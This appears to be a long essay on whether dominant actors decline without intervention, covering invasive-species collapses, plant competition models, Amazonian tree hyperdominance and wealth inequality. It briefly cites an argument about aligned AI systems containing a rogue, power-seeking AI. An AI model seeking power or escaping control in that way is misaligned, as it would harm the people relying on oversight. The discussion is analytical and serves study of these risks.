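# Does power concentration correct itself? The evidence from ecology and economic history, and what it implies for AI

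## What does it mean for concentrated power to correct itself?

Concentrated power corrects itself when a dominant actor declines through forces already at work around it, without deliberate intervention from outside. An example from nature is smooth cordgrass, a salt-marsh plant that invaded the Yangtze estuary in China. *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, 2017), a review of how invading populations rise and fall, describes a 16-year record of the invasion. The cordgrass spread for five years, but its beds trapped sediment, so the tide covered them for less and less time, dead stems piled up, and the plant declined. The usual example from markets is a company with no competitors that raises its prices. The high prices attract newcomers, who undercut the company until it loses its dominance. This is roughly why the American legal scholar Frank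 Easterbrook described monopoly as self-destructive. Some writers expect something similar of artificial intelligence. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that a population of AI systems could contain and shut down a rogue member, provided that enough of the others are aligned with human interests and that attack is not much easier than defence.

In all these settings, dominance means holding a share of resources, space, sales or force large enough to shape what others can do. A check is anything that limits or reverses dominance, such as a predator, a competitor, a shortage or a law. Bystanders are those harmed by a dominant actor and too weak to check it, such as native plants shaded by an invasive one, or a colonised people.

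A check on a dominant species can be severe without reducing its dominance. When zebra mussels first invaded the Hudson River, 46% of them died each year. Over the next 20 years, annual mortality rose above 99%, partly because native blue crabs ate more of them. Yet Strayer and colleagues report that the number of mussels in the river did not change, because enough young ones settled each year to replace those that died. Other checks keep a dominant species' numbers stable. In *Direct evidence that density-dependent regulation underpins the temporal stability of abundant species*, Henderson and Magurran (2014) analyzed 33 years of monthly records on 81 fish species. They found that the most common species stayed the most common throughout, and that their numbers varied least because negative feedback slowed their growth whenever they became more numerous.

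### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that dominance is sometimes checked. One well-documented case, such as the Yangtze cordgrass, is enough to establish this.

A stronger version of the claim holds that the check usually arrives before the dominant actor has done lasting damage. No single case can establish this. We would need to count dominant actors, including those that never declined, and record when any decline and any lasting damage occurred for each.

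The strongest version of the claim is that checks are so reliable that nobody needs to act. A high rate of correction is not enough to justify that advice, because the damage done when correction fails matters too. Suppose that nine in ten invaders collapse unaided after doing damage worth 5, that the tenth never collapses and does damage worth 100, and that removing any invader early costs 10. Waiting then leads to average damage of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5, so early removal is better even though most invaders collapse on their own. If the worst case were mild enough, waiting would be better, so anyone who recommends waiting needs to estimate the worst case as well as the rate of correction.

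### Five tests

Testing any of these versions requires evidence on how often and how fast correction happens, what causes it, whether another dominant actor takes over, and whether the bystanders recover.

Invasive species are species that people have introduced outside their native range, where they spread and do harm. Ecologists disagree about how often their populations collapse after an initial outbreak. Strayer and colleagues quote one standard book that described such collapses as "not common" and another that called decline after dominance a "common dynamic". Long records are scarce, and the usual measure of collapse is poor. Ecologists tend to measure the drop from the highest count to a later low, but any noisy series has a high point with lower points after it. When Strayer and colleagues applied this measure to simulated populations that had no underlying collapse, they frequently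 found one anyway.

Whether a correction is fast enough depends on how quickly the harm builds up. A decline in year ten is prompt if the damage takes a century to build up, but too late to help if the damage was complete by year four. Observers also typically cannot demonstrate a collapse until several years after it has happened, so managers deciding whether to wait will often not know whether the correction has begun.

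The cause of a decline matters because people are often responsible for it. They poison, trap and harvest invaders, or release their natural enemies, and studies document this kind of control in a higher proportion of cases than the other mechanisms behind collapses. Strayer and colleagues point out that when people suppress a population, its decline is not evidence that invaders go away on their own. Similarly, when a court breaks up a company, the company's power has been checked but has not corrected itself. The cause also affects how long the decline lasts. An invader that accumulates enemies may stay rare, whereas one that fades from a field as the vegetation matures can thrive again in the next ploughed field.

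A dominant species can also decline because another introduced species replaces it, which looks like a correction if we track only the first species. In much of the Great Lakes, the zebra mussel declined because a close relative, the quagga mussel, arrived later and outcompeted it. Strayer and colleagues describe a vast increase in the combined population of invading mussels and in its effects on the rest of the ecosystem. In Iceland, an introduced lupin enriched the soil with nitrogen until a second introduced plant, which needs rich soil, could take its place.

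The last test is whether the bystanders recover. A count of collapses is least able to address this one, because an invader's effects can lag behind its numbers or outlast the invader. Suppose someone releases a predatory fish into ten lakes, each with its own unique species of minnow. By year four the predator has eaten the last minnow in every lake. By year eight, short of food, its population has fallen by 95% in nine of the ten lakes. A researcher who counts collapses will record a success rate of 90%, with a cause internal to the lakes and no new predator in charge. But all ten minnow species are extinct, and the predator declined because it had eaten them. The correction depended on the harm that one might have hoped it would prevent. If a parasite had caused the same collapses in year three, the success rate would be the same, but there would still be minnows left to breed.

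### The balance of nature

The expectation that nature will put things right is far older than ecology. *The “Balance of Nature”* (Simberloff, 2014) traces it to ancient Greece, where the historian Herodotus wondered how animals kept up their numbers when other animals ate them. He concluded that the gods had made predators breed more slowly than prey. William Derham, an English writer on religion and nature, was probably the first to use the word "balance" for this, in 1714. Later that century, the French naturalist Buffon described something closer to self-correction. He thought that every species swings between rarity and abundance, and that weather, predators and competition for food bring it back whenever it grows too numerous. In the 1800s, the American writer George Perkins Marsh wrote, in a passage quoted in the essay *Environmental Ethics*, that nature "sets herself at once to repair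 the superficial damage", provided people leave the land undisturbed.

Doubts about the balance of nature go back at least to Alfred Russel Wallace, who worked out natural selection independently of Darwin. In about 1855, he wrote in a notebook, "Some species exclude all others in particular tracts. Where is the balance?" He also could not see what it would mean to say that a balance survives while locusts strip a region bare. In 1930, Charles Elton, one of the founders of animal ecology, wrote that the balance of nature "does not exist, and perhaps never has existed", because the numbers of wild animals vary all the time and by irregular amounts.

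Well into the twentieth century, defenders of the idea could point out that some populations grow more slowly as they become denser. A leading textbook of 1949 treated this feedback as proof of a general equilibrium. In 1967 the biologists Paul Ehrlich and Charles Birch mocked a cruder form of the reasoning, that because a species' numbers have neither risen to infinity nor fallen to zero over thousands of generations, something must be regulating them. But every species still alive fits that description, however much its numbers have changed.

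Academic ecologists have since dropped the term. Simberloff calls it a panchreston, a word with so many meanings that it explains nothing. Ecologists still recognize feedback, which the fish records show, but they no longer presume that it will return any given system to its earlier state. *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, a study of waterbirds returning to 53 patches of habitat, found that their numbers were still out of equilibrium long after the patches gained legal protection.

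*Regulation in ecological systems* (Leite, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why no such presumption is safe. Leite and colleagues searched 14 review articles and two textbooks for any part of an ecosystem that specialises in regulating the rest, as hormones regulate a mammal's blood sugar. They found no proposal of one. Regulation took place either inside single organisms or through feedback among predators, prey and resources. The sample is small, and they don't rule out such a specialist. They suggest looking at plants that release scents under insect attack and so attract the insects' predators. But if the general pattern holds, a species that becomes too common is held back only where its neighbours happen to limit it. They also cite the philosopher Gregory Cooper, who complained that people watch a population return to its old level, call this regulation, and then offer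 regulation as the explanation. Cooper held that each case needs its own evidence on whether anything regulates the population.

The idea of a balance of nature is still popular with the public. It also shaped American rules on the heated water that industrial plants discharge. *Modernizing thermal discharge assessments for the 21st century* reports that the definitions in those rules reflect the concept of balance in the 1949 textbook. *Ambiguous, circular and polysemous* (Zimmerman and Cuddington, 2007) found that American undergraduates thought the balance of nature described real ecosystems, even after instruction in ecology, although their definitions of it often contradicted one another. In *The ‘balance of nature’ is an enduring concept. But it’s wrong* (Root, 2019), the ecologist Kim Cuddington says the public holds two versions of the idea, one in which the balance is delicate and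 easily upset and another in which it is powerful enough to correct any disturbance. "They're both wrong," Cuddington says. Corinne Zimmerman, a psychologist, worries in the same article about the second version, because people who think that nature will look after itself see no need to cut their carbon emissions.

The second version comes up when people think about invasive species. Strayer and colleagues describe a survey in the Netherlands by Verbrugge and colleagues (2013), in which an overwhelming majority of respondents believed that nature tends to return to its original state after an invasion. Strayer and colleagues also name three popular books, by Emma Marris, Ken Thompson and Fred Pearce, that often assert some form of this belief, and quote Pearce's claim that introduced species "usually swiftly die out or settle down and become model eco-citizens". Ecologists lack the data to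 settle whether this usually happens or whether it happens quickly.

Thompson makes a different and stronger case, at least as Science News summarises it in *‘Where Do Camels Belong?’ explores invasive species*. He argues that many invaders moved in only after people had made a place unfit for its native species, and that eradication can do more harm than the invader. For example, flies released to control spotted knapweed, a European plant now widespread in the United States, ended up feeding deer mice. The mice multiplied and ate the seeds of native plants, while the knapweed persisted. Thompson also admits exceptions, including the brown tree snake on Guam and the cane toad in Australia. His argument doesn't depend on invaders declining by themselves, so a reader could accept all of it as a reason for restraint and still reject self-correction. Strayer and colleagues think it "particularly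 unwise" to do nothing on the assumption that a troublesome species will soon disappear.

### What an analogy can show

Arguments from mussels to companies, or from either to AI systems, rely on analogy. Two things are alike in some known ways and one has a further feature, so the other may have it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes two conclusions that such an argument might aim for: a modest one, that an idea deserves investigation, and an ambitious one, that it has a certain probability of being true.

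John Stuart Mill thought that each resemblance between two things makes a further resemblance slightly more probable, unless we know it to be irrelevant. But it is hard to know which resemblances are irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein observed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that gives us no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. Nobody has produced an acceptable general rule for telling good analogies from bad ones, so we cannot turn a list of similarities into a number. Analogies do allow precise predictions in special cases. For example, engineers can calculate the stresses in a planned structure from water flowing through pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. Nothing of that kind links species to companies, let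 alone to AI systems.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed two conditions that are more useful for this purpose. The similarities must be causally connected to the feature being carried over, and the second case must not be known to lack anything essential to that cause. According to the encyclopedia, the causal condition is somewhat too strict, since Benjamin Franklin reasoned well from laboratory sparks to lightning without knowing the cause of either. Franklin still called for an experiment to test his reasoning.

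Newcomers can undercut a monopolist, and parasites can catch up with an invading plant. In both cases, the dominant actor's success creates an opening for others to exploit. This mechanism corrects concentrated power only if someone is able to exploit the opening before the dominant actor closes it. The comparison shows that such a mechanism exists, but we need evidence about AI systems themselves to determine whether they meet these conditions.

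Ecological cases can't be used to calculate the odds that concentrated power will collapse. Even if seven in ten invasive species collapsed, that would not mean a monopoly or a power-seeking AI system had a 70% chance of collapsing, because the figure would describe only invasive species. Applying a collapse rate to new cases is risky even within ecology. Strayer and colleagues suspect that collapses are especially likely on islands and in lakes, where food runs out sooner and surplus animals have nowhere to go, so a rate from islands could badly mislead someone managing an invasion on a continent.

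## What keeps one species from crowding out the rest?

When two species depend on the same scarce resource in the same place, one will turn it into offspring slightly faster, and its advantage will compound until the other disappears. Ecologists call this the competitive exclusion principle. Yet one hectare of lowland tropical forest can contain more than 250 tree species, as ter Steege, Henkel and colleagues note in *Rarity of monodominance in hyperdiverse Amazonian forests* (2019), and all of them need light, water and much the same nutrients. Something must be holding back the better competitors, and a simple model shows how strong it has to be.

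### A model of two competitors

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked separately in the early twentieth century, gave their names to the standard model of competition. It follows the numbers of two species, N1 and N2:

growth of species 1 = r1 × N1 × (1 − (N1 + a12 × N2) / K1)

growth of species 2 = r2 × N2 × (1 − (N2 + a21 × N1) / K2)

Here r1 and r2 are the rates at which each species multiplies when it has plenty of room. K1 and K2 are the carrying capacities, the numbers at which each species would level off if it lived alone. The term a12 converts members of species 2 into an equivalent number of species 1. If a12 is 0.5, two members of species 2 take up as much of species 1's room as one member of species 1. Similarly, a21 measures how much of species 2's room each member of species 1 takes up. A species stops growing when its own numbers and the converted numbers of its rival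 add up to its carrying capacity.

Suppose that K1 = 100, K2 = 80, a12 = 0.5 and a21 = 0.6. If a few members of species 2 arrive where species 1 has already reached 100, the residents take up 0.6 × 100 = 60 of species 2's 80 places, so the newcomers have room to increase. If a few members of species 1 arrive among 80 members of species 2, the residents take up 0.5 × 80 = 40 of species 1's 100 places, so species 1 increases too. Neither species can keep the other out, so both persist. Their numbers settle where N1 + 0.5 × N2 = 100 and N2 + 0.6 × N1 = 80, which gives about 86 of species 1 and 29 of species 2.

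If a21 rises to 0.9, a hundred members of species 1 take up the equivalent of 90 places for species 2, which has only 80. Any newcomers of species 2 dwindle, while species 1 can still increase from low numbers, so species 2 disappears and species 1 settles at 100. The tipping point is a21 = 0.8, the ratio of K2 to K1.

Species 2 loses at 0.9 because species 1 then limits its rival more than it limits itself, even though a member of species 1 still takes up less of species 2's room than another member of species 2 would. Each additional member of species 1 lowers its own species' growth rate by 1/100, or 1%, of the maximum. It lowers the growth rate of species 2 by 0.6/80, or 0.75%, in the original example, and by 0.9/80, or about 1.1%, after the change. For both species to persist, each must limit itself more than it limits its rival. A species that meets this condition does worse as its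 share of the community rises and better as its share falls. This pattern, called negative frequency dependence, allows a rare species to recover.

If the condition fails for both species, whichever arrives first keeps the other out. With a21 at 0.9 and a12 at 1.5, for example, neither species can increase from low numbers where the other is established.

Species can coexist in very unequal numbers. If a21 is 0.79, just below the tipping point, and the other values are as before, both species persist, but species 1 makes up 98% of the community, with about 99 members to species 2's fewer than two. A real population as small as species 2's would probably soon die out by chance, which the model doesn't include.

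### How a species comes to limit itself

Specialised enemies are one source of self-limitation. In the early 1970s the ecologists Daniel Janzen and Joseph Connell independently proposed that such enemies explain the diversity of tropical forests. As *The role of genetic distance in modulating intraspecific plant–soil interactions* describes the idea, soil microbes and plant-eating animals that attack one species of tree accumulate around its adults. Seedlings of that species are then less likely to survive nearby, which leaves space for other species. As a species becomes more common, its seedlings have fewer places to grow away from these enemies.

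Microbiologists call a similar effect "kill the winner". A virus that infects one strain of bacteria spreads more easily when that strain is abundant, so epidemics tend to strike whichever strain is doing best. An enemy that attacked every species equally would not have this effect. But a predator that eats many species can protect weaker competitors if it prefers the strongest one, as some keystone predators do.

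Trade-offs limit how far a winner can spread. Ter Steege and colleagues describe how Amazonian soils are difficult for trees in different ways. White sands are poor in nutrients and often dry, floodplains can be under water for 300 days a year, and soils on higher ground contain potentially toxic amounts of iron and aluminium. No tree can compete well on all of these soils, so most of the common species show a clear preference for one. Once a species fills its preferred soil, it competes mainly with its own kind. But this kind of trade-off does not protect weaker species that need the same soil.

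Species can also divide up space. *Spatial structure promotes coexistence, resilience, and synergy in microbial communities* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare microbes that share well-mixed nutrients with microbes that each feed in their own patch. With two species, the model has no steady state in which both survive when nutrients are well mixed, but they can coexist when they feed separately. In larger communities, more species survived as feeding became more separate. Even partial separation helped, though how much depended on how easily nutrients diffused between patches.

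Limits on food, light and space cap every population. Henderson and Magurran's analysis of fish records suggests that feedback from such limits steadies the most common species. But a shared limit doesn't protect the weaker competitor, because competition for a scarce resource causes exclusion. A limit helps the weaker species only if the dominant one runs short of something that its rival needs less.

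Finally, disturbance may interrupt exclusion before it is complete. When a large tree falls, fast-growing pioneer species can colonise the gap. If this keeps forests diverse, a single species should be most dominant in the plots with the fewest pioneers. Ter Steege and colleagues tested this in Amazonia and initially seemed to find the pattern. But very few plots had many pioneers, and when the researchers resampled the data to allow for this, they no longer found a significant relationship.

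### Do species limit themselves in the wild?

The best evidence comes from plants. *Competition and coexistence in plant communities* (Adler et al., 2018) screened more than 5,400 publications and found 39 studies that had measured competition both within and between species on land. In 67% of the species pairs, plants harmed both their own species and the other, and competition within a species was on average four to five times as strong as competition between species. In nearly all the other pairs, plants competed with their own species and helped the other. Earlier reviews had found little support for the idea that competition is stronger within species than between them.

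The four-to-fivefold difference probably overstates how safe these species are from one another. Tuck and colleagues (2018) suggest that competition has already pushed wild plants into the spots where they compete best. Measurements there will show that species barely affect each other, but if a competitor disappears, the others may expand into its ground more than those measurements predict. *Weak interspecific interactions in a sagebrush steppe* (2018) reports a similar conflict. An earlier model had shown surprisingly weak competition among four dominant species, but when Peter Adler tested it by removing all the perennial grasses or the dominant shrub, the results conflicted with the earlier observations. Also, researchers can study competition in the wild only between species that still live together, so their results can't show how often one species eliminates another when the two first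 meet.

Hülsmann, Chisholm and colleagues (2024), in *Latitudinal patterns in stabilizing density dependence of forest communities*, looked for self-limitation in 23 forest plots of 6 to 52 hectares, from the tropics to the temperate zone. They recorded which saplings died between censuses, typically about five years apart, and estimated how much a sapling's risk of dying rose when more of its neighbours belonged to its own species. They held total crowding constant because neighbours of every species take light and water, and only the additional harm from a sapling's own species gives other species an advantage.

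Saplings did worse among their own species, on average, at 22 of the 23 sites. An increase from the lower to the upper quartile of own-species density raised annual mortality by a relative 6.6% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 10.6%), for example from 2% to about 2.13%. The effect is small, but it recurs every year, and the study did not cover seeds and seedlings, which may suffer more.

Janzen and Connell's idea implies that self-limitation should be stronger in the tropics, where there are more tree species. Hülsmann and colleagues found that one additional neighbour of the same species, with a trunk 2 cm thick and a metre away, raised a sapling's mortality by 0.41% in tropical forests and 0.26% in temperate ones. But the trend with latitude was not statistically significant.

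Hülsmann and colleagues did find a difference between rare and common species in the tropics, but it complicates the claim that enemies hit common species hardest. One more neighbour of the same species raised mortality by 0.76% in species with one tree per hectare, but by only 0.30% in species with a hundred. A common species has more such neighbours, so the total effect on it could still be larger. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that strong self-limitation keeps the rare species rare. If they are right, the common species are common partly because this check is weak for them. Being common could also weaken the check, because a common tree's pathogens may already be present everywhere it grows, so one more neighbour would make little difference.

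It is also unclear whether self-limitation preserves the diversity of these forests. In simulations, it tends to reduce diversity when the standard deviation of its strength across species exceeds about 0.4 times the average, because the species that limit themselves most are at a disadvantage. The variation exceeded that threshold at 19 of the 22 real forest sites where species limited themselves on average, and the standard deviation was typically about as large as the average. Hülsmann and colleagues caution against comparing their estimates directly with the simulations, partly because outbreaks of pests and disease may have made the differences between species look larger than they are in the long run.

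A later paper, *Higher-order interactions enhance the latitudinal tree diversity gradient*, describes the evidence on latitude as mixed and argues for looking beyond interactions between pairs of neighbours. It also notes that neighbours can help each other. Trees of the same species can share beneficial root fungi, for example, which works against self-limitation.

### A few species make up most of the forest

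Even in an undisturbed forest, some tree species are far more common than others. *Hyperdominance in the Amazonian tree flora* (ter Steege et al., 2013) extrapolates from 1,170 plots to estimate that Amazonia has roughly 16,000 tree species and that 227 of them, or 1.4%, account for half of all its trees. Ecologists call these species hyperdominant.

Later work produced a similar picture on three continents. *Consistent patterns of common species across tropical tree communities* drew on about a million trees in 1,568 places, all in intact old-growth forest:

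| Region | Estimated tree species | Species that make up half the trees | Share of species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonia | 13,826 | 299 | 2.2% |
| Africa | 4,638 | 104 | 2.2% |
| Southeast Asia | 11,963 | 278 | 2.3% |

These percentages depend on sample size. The hyperdominant share shrinks as researchers count more trees, because larger samples add rare species but few new common ones. In equal samples of about 78,000 trees from each continent, the share was nearly 7%. Direct counts still show great inequality. *Tropical rain forest conservation and the twin challenges of diversity and rarity* reports that in one network of tropical plots, 360 of 8,500 species made up about half of 4.5 million trees, while the rarest half of the species made up about 2%.

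No single species comes close to taking over Amazonia. If 227 species account for half the trees, each has about 0.2% of the total on average, and most of them are habitat specialists that dominate only one or two regions. Monopoly is rare even within a single hectare. Ter Steege and colleagues (2019) examined 1,946 plots, most of them about that size, and found only 50 in which one species made up more than half the trees. In 82% of the plots, no species made up more than a fifth. Researchers may have avoided the most uniform stands when choosing plots, although they chose some specifically to study them.

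Plots dominated by one species were often on uncommon soil types. Forest type explained 28% of the variation in dominance, which was highest in the types that cover the least area. Ter Steege and colleagues had expected dominance to go with particular traits, such as heavy seeds or a partnership with certain root fungi. Only coppicing, the ability to send up new shoots from the base or roots, was significantly linked to dominance. It lets a tree hold its position indefinitely. So the checks in these forests usually prevent one species from taking over, but a small minority of species still makes up most of the trees.

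### Inequality from chance alone

Common species are not necessarily better competitors. *Inequality in nature and society* (Scheffer, van Bavel and colleagues, 2017) shows that extreme inequality can arise by chance among equals. It describes a classroom game in which each player starts with $100. Each round, a dice roll gives each player a random percentage gain or loss, and a tax at the same rate for everyone keeps the total constant. Everyone has the same odds, but in the long run one player typically holds almost all the money.

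This happens because the gains and losses multiply. Suppose two players start with $100 each, and one gains 20% five times while the other loses 20% five times. Before tax, they have $249 and $33. Another 20% gain would add $50 to the lucky player's wealth and less than $7 to the unlucky one's. Changes in dollars shrink as a player nears zero, so Scheffer and colleagues call poverty a "sticky" state. A species whose numbers rise and fall by random percentages with the weather faces the same difficulty when it is rare. *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth* (Fargione, Lehman and Polasky, 2011) had reached a similar result for business owners. When returns varied between owners and over time, the share of wealth held by a few of them approached 100%.

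Dominance based on luck isn't permanent. In the two-player version of the model, one player has nearly all the wealth at any given time, but the two occasionally change places, which leaves it just as concentrated as before.

Scheffer and colleagues identify two kinds of force that reduce this concentration. One is a small inflow that doesn't depend on present size, such as seeds arriving from a neighbouring forest or savings from wages. It lifts those at the bottom out of the sticky state, and in the simulations it regularly ended spells of dominance. The other is natural enemies, which worsen the odds for whichever species is most abundant. The game has no equivalent, because a player's odds are the same at any level of wealth. Scheffer and colleagues cite earlier work by the ecologist John Terborgh for the claim that enemies do proportionally more harm to abundant species, and they point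 to some invasive species whose populations exploded after they left their enemies behind.

General catastrophes are much less effective at reducing concentration. A disaster that takes the same percentage from everyone leaves every share unchanged. In the model, neither occasional destruction of capital nor economic growth reduced inequality much.

### The parallel with wealth

Scheffer and colleagues calculated the Gini index, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (maximum inequality), for natural communities ranging from gut bacteria to trees and fish. The values were similar to those for household wealth in 181 countries. But they found no natural counterpart in human societies to the enemies that limit dominant species. Wealthy people tend to gain the power to set rules that protect their wealth, and major wars reduce inequality only for a time. Lasting restraint has come from institutions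 such as taxes.

They also argue that these institutions weaken when societies grow in scale. In western Europe between the 12th and 14th centuries, guilds and village communities limited how much land and capital anyone could accumulate. International trade, migration and centralised states then moved economic life beyond the reach of local rules, and inequality rose for a long time. From the late 19th century, nation states introduced new restraints such as inheritance taxes and welfare systems, but in recent decades the richest have been able to move their wealth across borders. In Utrecht University's *Upscaling is a catalyst for inequality*, the historian and co-author Bas van Bavel calls for a global counterbalance.

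This is a plausible reading of the history, but it relies on two episodes in one part of the world. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler cause, scale, may also contribute, because a person can accumulate more wealth in a global economy than in a village. Separating the two explanations would require comparing societies that kept their equalising institutions as they grew with societies that lost them.

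The parallel between species and wealth calls for caution because a species is a collection of individuals, while a household's wealth belongs to a few people. A tree of a hyperdominant species doesn't get more light or soil because its species has a billion members elsewhere. Scheffer and colleagues note that individuals within a species typically hold fairly equal amounts of resources, and they deny that their findings make wealth inequality "natural". However, *The ecology of wealth inequality in animal societies* describes unequal access to resources as a general feature of animal societies, which complicates the claim about equality within species.

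Similar Gini values are also weak evidence of a shared cause. *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality* warns that such measures lump together variation with different causes, from inherited advantages to luck. Two distributions can have the same Gini value even if one results from talent and the other from chance.

Chance may not explain the dominance of some trees, either. According to *Tree species hyperdominance and rarity in the South American Cerrado*, the most common trees in both Amazonia and the Cerrado, Brazil's vast savanna, are more dominant than predicted by neutral theory, which treats all species as equivalent and attributes differences in their abundance to chance. Proposed explanations for Amazonia include resistance to disease and cultivation by people before Columbus. This is probably less of a problem for Scheffer and colleagues' model than for older neutral models.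 In the older models, chance affects each tree separately, so its effects largely average out in a big population, whereas in theirs a bad year can reduce a whole species. Still, if disease resistance made some trees dominant, they became so by escaping one of the main checks on other species.

The parallel gives little support to the idea that concentrated wealth corrects itself, because guild rules and inheritance taxes are deliberate interventions. Without them, the other players in the chance model have only a small prospect that the leader's luck will run out and someone else will take the leader's place.

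## Do invasive species decline on their own?

Each biological invasion is an unplanned test of whether new checks form on a successful species. An invader arrives in a place where few of its usual enemies live, often in a recorded year, so ecologists can follow what happens next. That is harder in an old forest, where natural enemies were present long before anyone counted the trees. Some species have also invaded many separate lakes or islands, so researchers can compare the places where a population fell with the places where it didn't.

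Enemy release is the advantage an introduced species gains by leaving its predators, parasites and diseases behind. It loses fewer individuals and so multiplies faster, and over generations it may evolve to put less energy into defence and more into growth and reproduction. Strayer and colleagues describe related advantages. For example, native prey may not recognise a new kind of predator, and an invader may feed on something that no resident species eats.

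Enemy accumulation is the gradual loss of that advantage. Enemies from the old range may arrive later, or resident predators and parasites may become better at attacking the newcomer. If the new enemies are effective enough, the population goes through a boom and bust, a rapid rise followed by a large and lasting fall. Ecologists attribute boom and bust to this sequence more often than to any other cause.

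It isn't clear that every invader goes through the first step, leaving its enemies behind. *No Evidence of Enemy Release in Pathogen and Microbial Communities* compared common wasps in their native and introduced ranges and found about as many kinds of microbe in both. Enemy release is still possible, because a few deadly diseases could matter more than the total number of microbes. Wasp numbers swing widely in England but not in the introduced range, which would make sense if the wasps had left an important disease behind.

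### How often do invaders collapse?

The case that collapses are rare rests mainly on *Now you See them, Now you don't!* (2004), in which Simberloff and Gibbons looked for introduced populations that had fallen by at least 90% in less than 30 years. They concluded that "spontaneous population crashes are a minor phenomenon in invasion biology". Two species, the giant African snail and Canadian pondweed, did seem to collapse repeatedly after spreading fast. But several other well-known collapses may have been low points in a recurring cycle, and some were probably caused by a competitor that people introduced later. Simberloff and Gibbons also reported that reliable long-term data were scarce, so they could have missed many unrecorded collapses.

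Strayer and colleagues cite Aagaard and Lockwood (2016) as opposing evidence. Aagaard and Lockwood had better records, though only for birds. They used the Christmas Bird Count, in which volunteers record all the birds they find within a fixed circle on one day each year, to track exotic birds in Hawaii, Puerto Rico, Los Angeles and Miami. They counted a population as collapsed if it fell at least 90% from its peak within ten years and stayed that low for at least three years. Of 44 populations, 16 collapsed, and the fall took just under four years on average.

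Sixteen of the 44 populations collapsed, or 36%, but the 44 were not a sample of all exotic birds. Aagaard and Lockwood began with 68 populations and left out those that had never declined, along with any whose decline might be due to hunting or management. If none of the 24 excluded populations had collapsed unaided, the rate among all 68 would be 24%. Four of the 16 populations that collapsed later climbed back above the threshold, and six others partly recovered before they fell again or died out.

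Some of these birds had never been common. At its peak, the yellow-faced grassquit in Hawaii was seen at a rate of 0.06 birds per hour of searching, or about one every 17 hours, and a population that small can disappear by chance. House sparrows, rock pigeons and spotted doves, all successful invaders, did not collapse at any of the sites where Aagaard and Lockwood followed them. But abundance alone doesn't protect an invader, because the common myna, which had the highest peak of any population in the data, collapsed in Hawaii.

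The two results are compatible. Simberloff and Gibbons collected reported crashes in all kinds of organisms, while Aagaard and Lockwood examined one group in four places, mostly on islands, where Strayer and colleagues expect collapses to be more likely. Neither study gives a collapse rate for invaders in general.

Ants provide some of the best evidence for self-correction. Lester and Gruber (2016) reviewed the most damaging invasive ants and found reports of collapses or substantial declines in nearly all of them. One of these is the Argentine ant, an aggressive species that forms huge colonies and can harm native animals. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* describes a survey by Cooling and colleagues of 150 sites in New Zealand where people had recorded Argentine ants. The ants had disappeared from 40% of the sites after surviving for 10 to 18 years. Many of the remaining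 populations had shrunk from numerous nests across several hectares to one or two nests with few workers.

The ants may have exhausted their food. Tillberg and colleagues found that Argentine ants eat less animal prey the longer they have occupied a site. Lester and Gruber suggest that a decline can then reinforce itself. Invasive ants tend to win fights by outnumbering their rivals, so a shrinking colony defends less food and shrinks further. They also argue that pesticides could delay a collapse that would have happened anyway. If they are right, waiting could sometimes be better than spraying, though this is still a hypothesis about one group of insects.

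Many long records show no such collapse. *Dynamics of Marenzelleria spp. Biomass and Environmental Variability* describes boom and bust as a pattern with "numerous exceptions", and reports that *Cercopagis pengoi*, a small introduced crustacean, became abundant in the eastern Gulf of Finland in the late 1990s and remains so. *Asynchronous declines of native and exotic insect predators reduce pest suppression potential* presents a 31-year record of ladybirds at one research station. Exotic species there peaked in 2005, declined, and peaked again in 2023. Someone checking between those peaks might have concluded that the exotic species were fading away. Native ladybirds at the station have declined steeply since 2016.

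Individual invaders can also decline while invasion as a whole continues. *Long-term contamination by non-native fish assemblages in a Neotropical floodplain* reports that the number of non-native fish species caught on the floodplain of the Paraná River in South America rose from 26 in 2000 to 39 in 2017, while the number of native species caught rose from 42 to 47. The local and regional managers surveyed in *Management Measures and Trends of Biological Invasions in Europe* thought that the number of invasive species, the area they occupy and their effects on native life were all still increasing, despite efforts at control. The managers' views are partly matters of judgement, and new arrivals can raise the totals even if older invaders are declining.

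### Why counts exaggerate collapses

Comparing the highest count with a later low can make ordinary noise look like a large bust. If a population stays at 100 animals for 30 years but each annual count is typically off by 30%, the highest count will probably be about 160 and the lowest one after it about 50, an apparent decline of roughly 70%.

In the standard simulation Strayer and colleagues used to measure this bias, the population fell by half from year 10, the counts had random errors of 30%, and the record continued for 30 years after the peak. The peak-to-trough measure tended to exaggerate the decline, sometimes badly, even though they smoothed the data with three-year averages, which should reduce the bias. The bias was worst when counts were noisy, records were short and the real decline was small.

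A test for lasting shifts in the average worked better. It checks whether a run of years differs significantly from the run before it. This test seldom found a bust where there was none, but it typically didn't detect a bust that began in year 10 until year 14 or 15.

An invasive species can decline sharply and then recover, as one did in a garden in La Rochelle, France. In *Population Dynamics of the Exotic Flatworm Obama nungara in an Invaded Garden*, Noël, Fourcade and colleagues (2025) analyzed four years of records kept by the garden's owner, who searched almost daily for a South American flatworm that eats earthworms and snails. He found 1,585 in September 2021. From May 2022 to July 2023, a period that included a severe drought, he found fewer than 100 every month. If he had stopped then, his records would have shown a fall of more than 90% that had lasted over a year. By April 2024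 the monthly count was back above 1,000, even though he had removed every flatworm he found.

Aagaard and Lockwood's results are less vulnerable to this problem because their definition of a collapse required a much larger fall and three years at low numbers. They also used simulations to estimate how likely it was that counting errors had produced each apparent collapse. For 15 of the 16 populations, the estimated probability that the collapse was real was above 90%.

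Much of the literature accepts weaker evidence of decline. Strayer and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on boom and bust in introduced species and found that 23 supported the claim of a boom and bust with a narrative rather than a numerical criterion. Among 29 papers that gave the size of the decline, nine reported falls of only 50% to 74%, well within the range noise can produce. A fifth of the studies covered five years or less. These papers can't show how common busts are, since ecologists are more likely to write about a population that has crashed than one that has stayed the same.

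### What brings an invader down?

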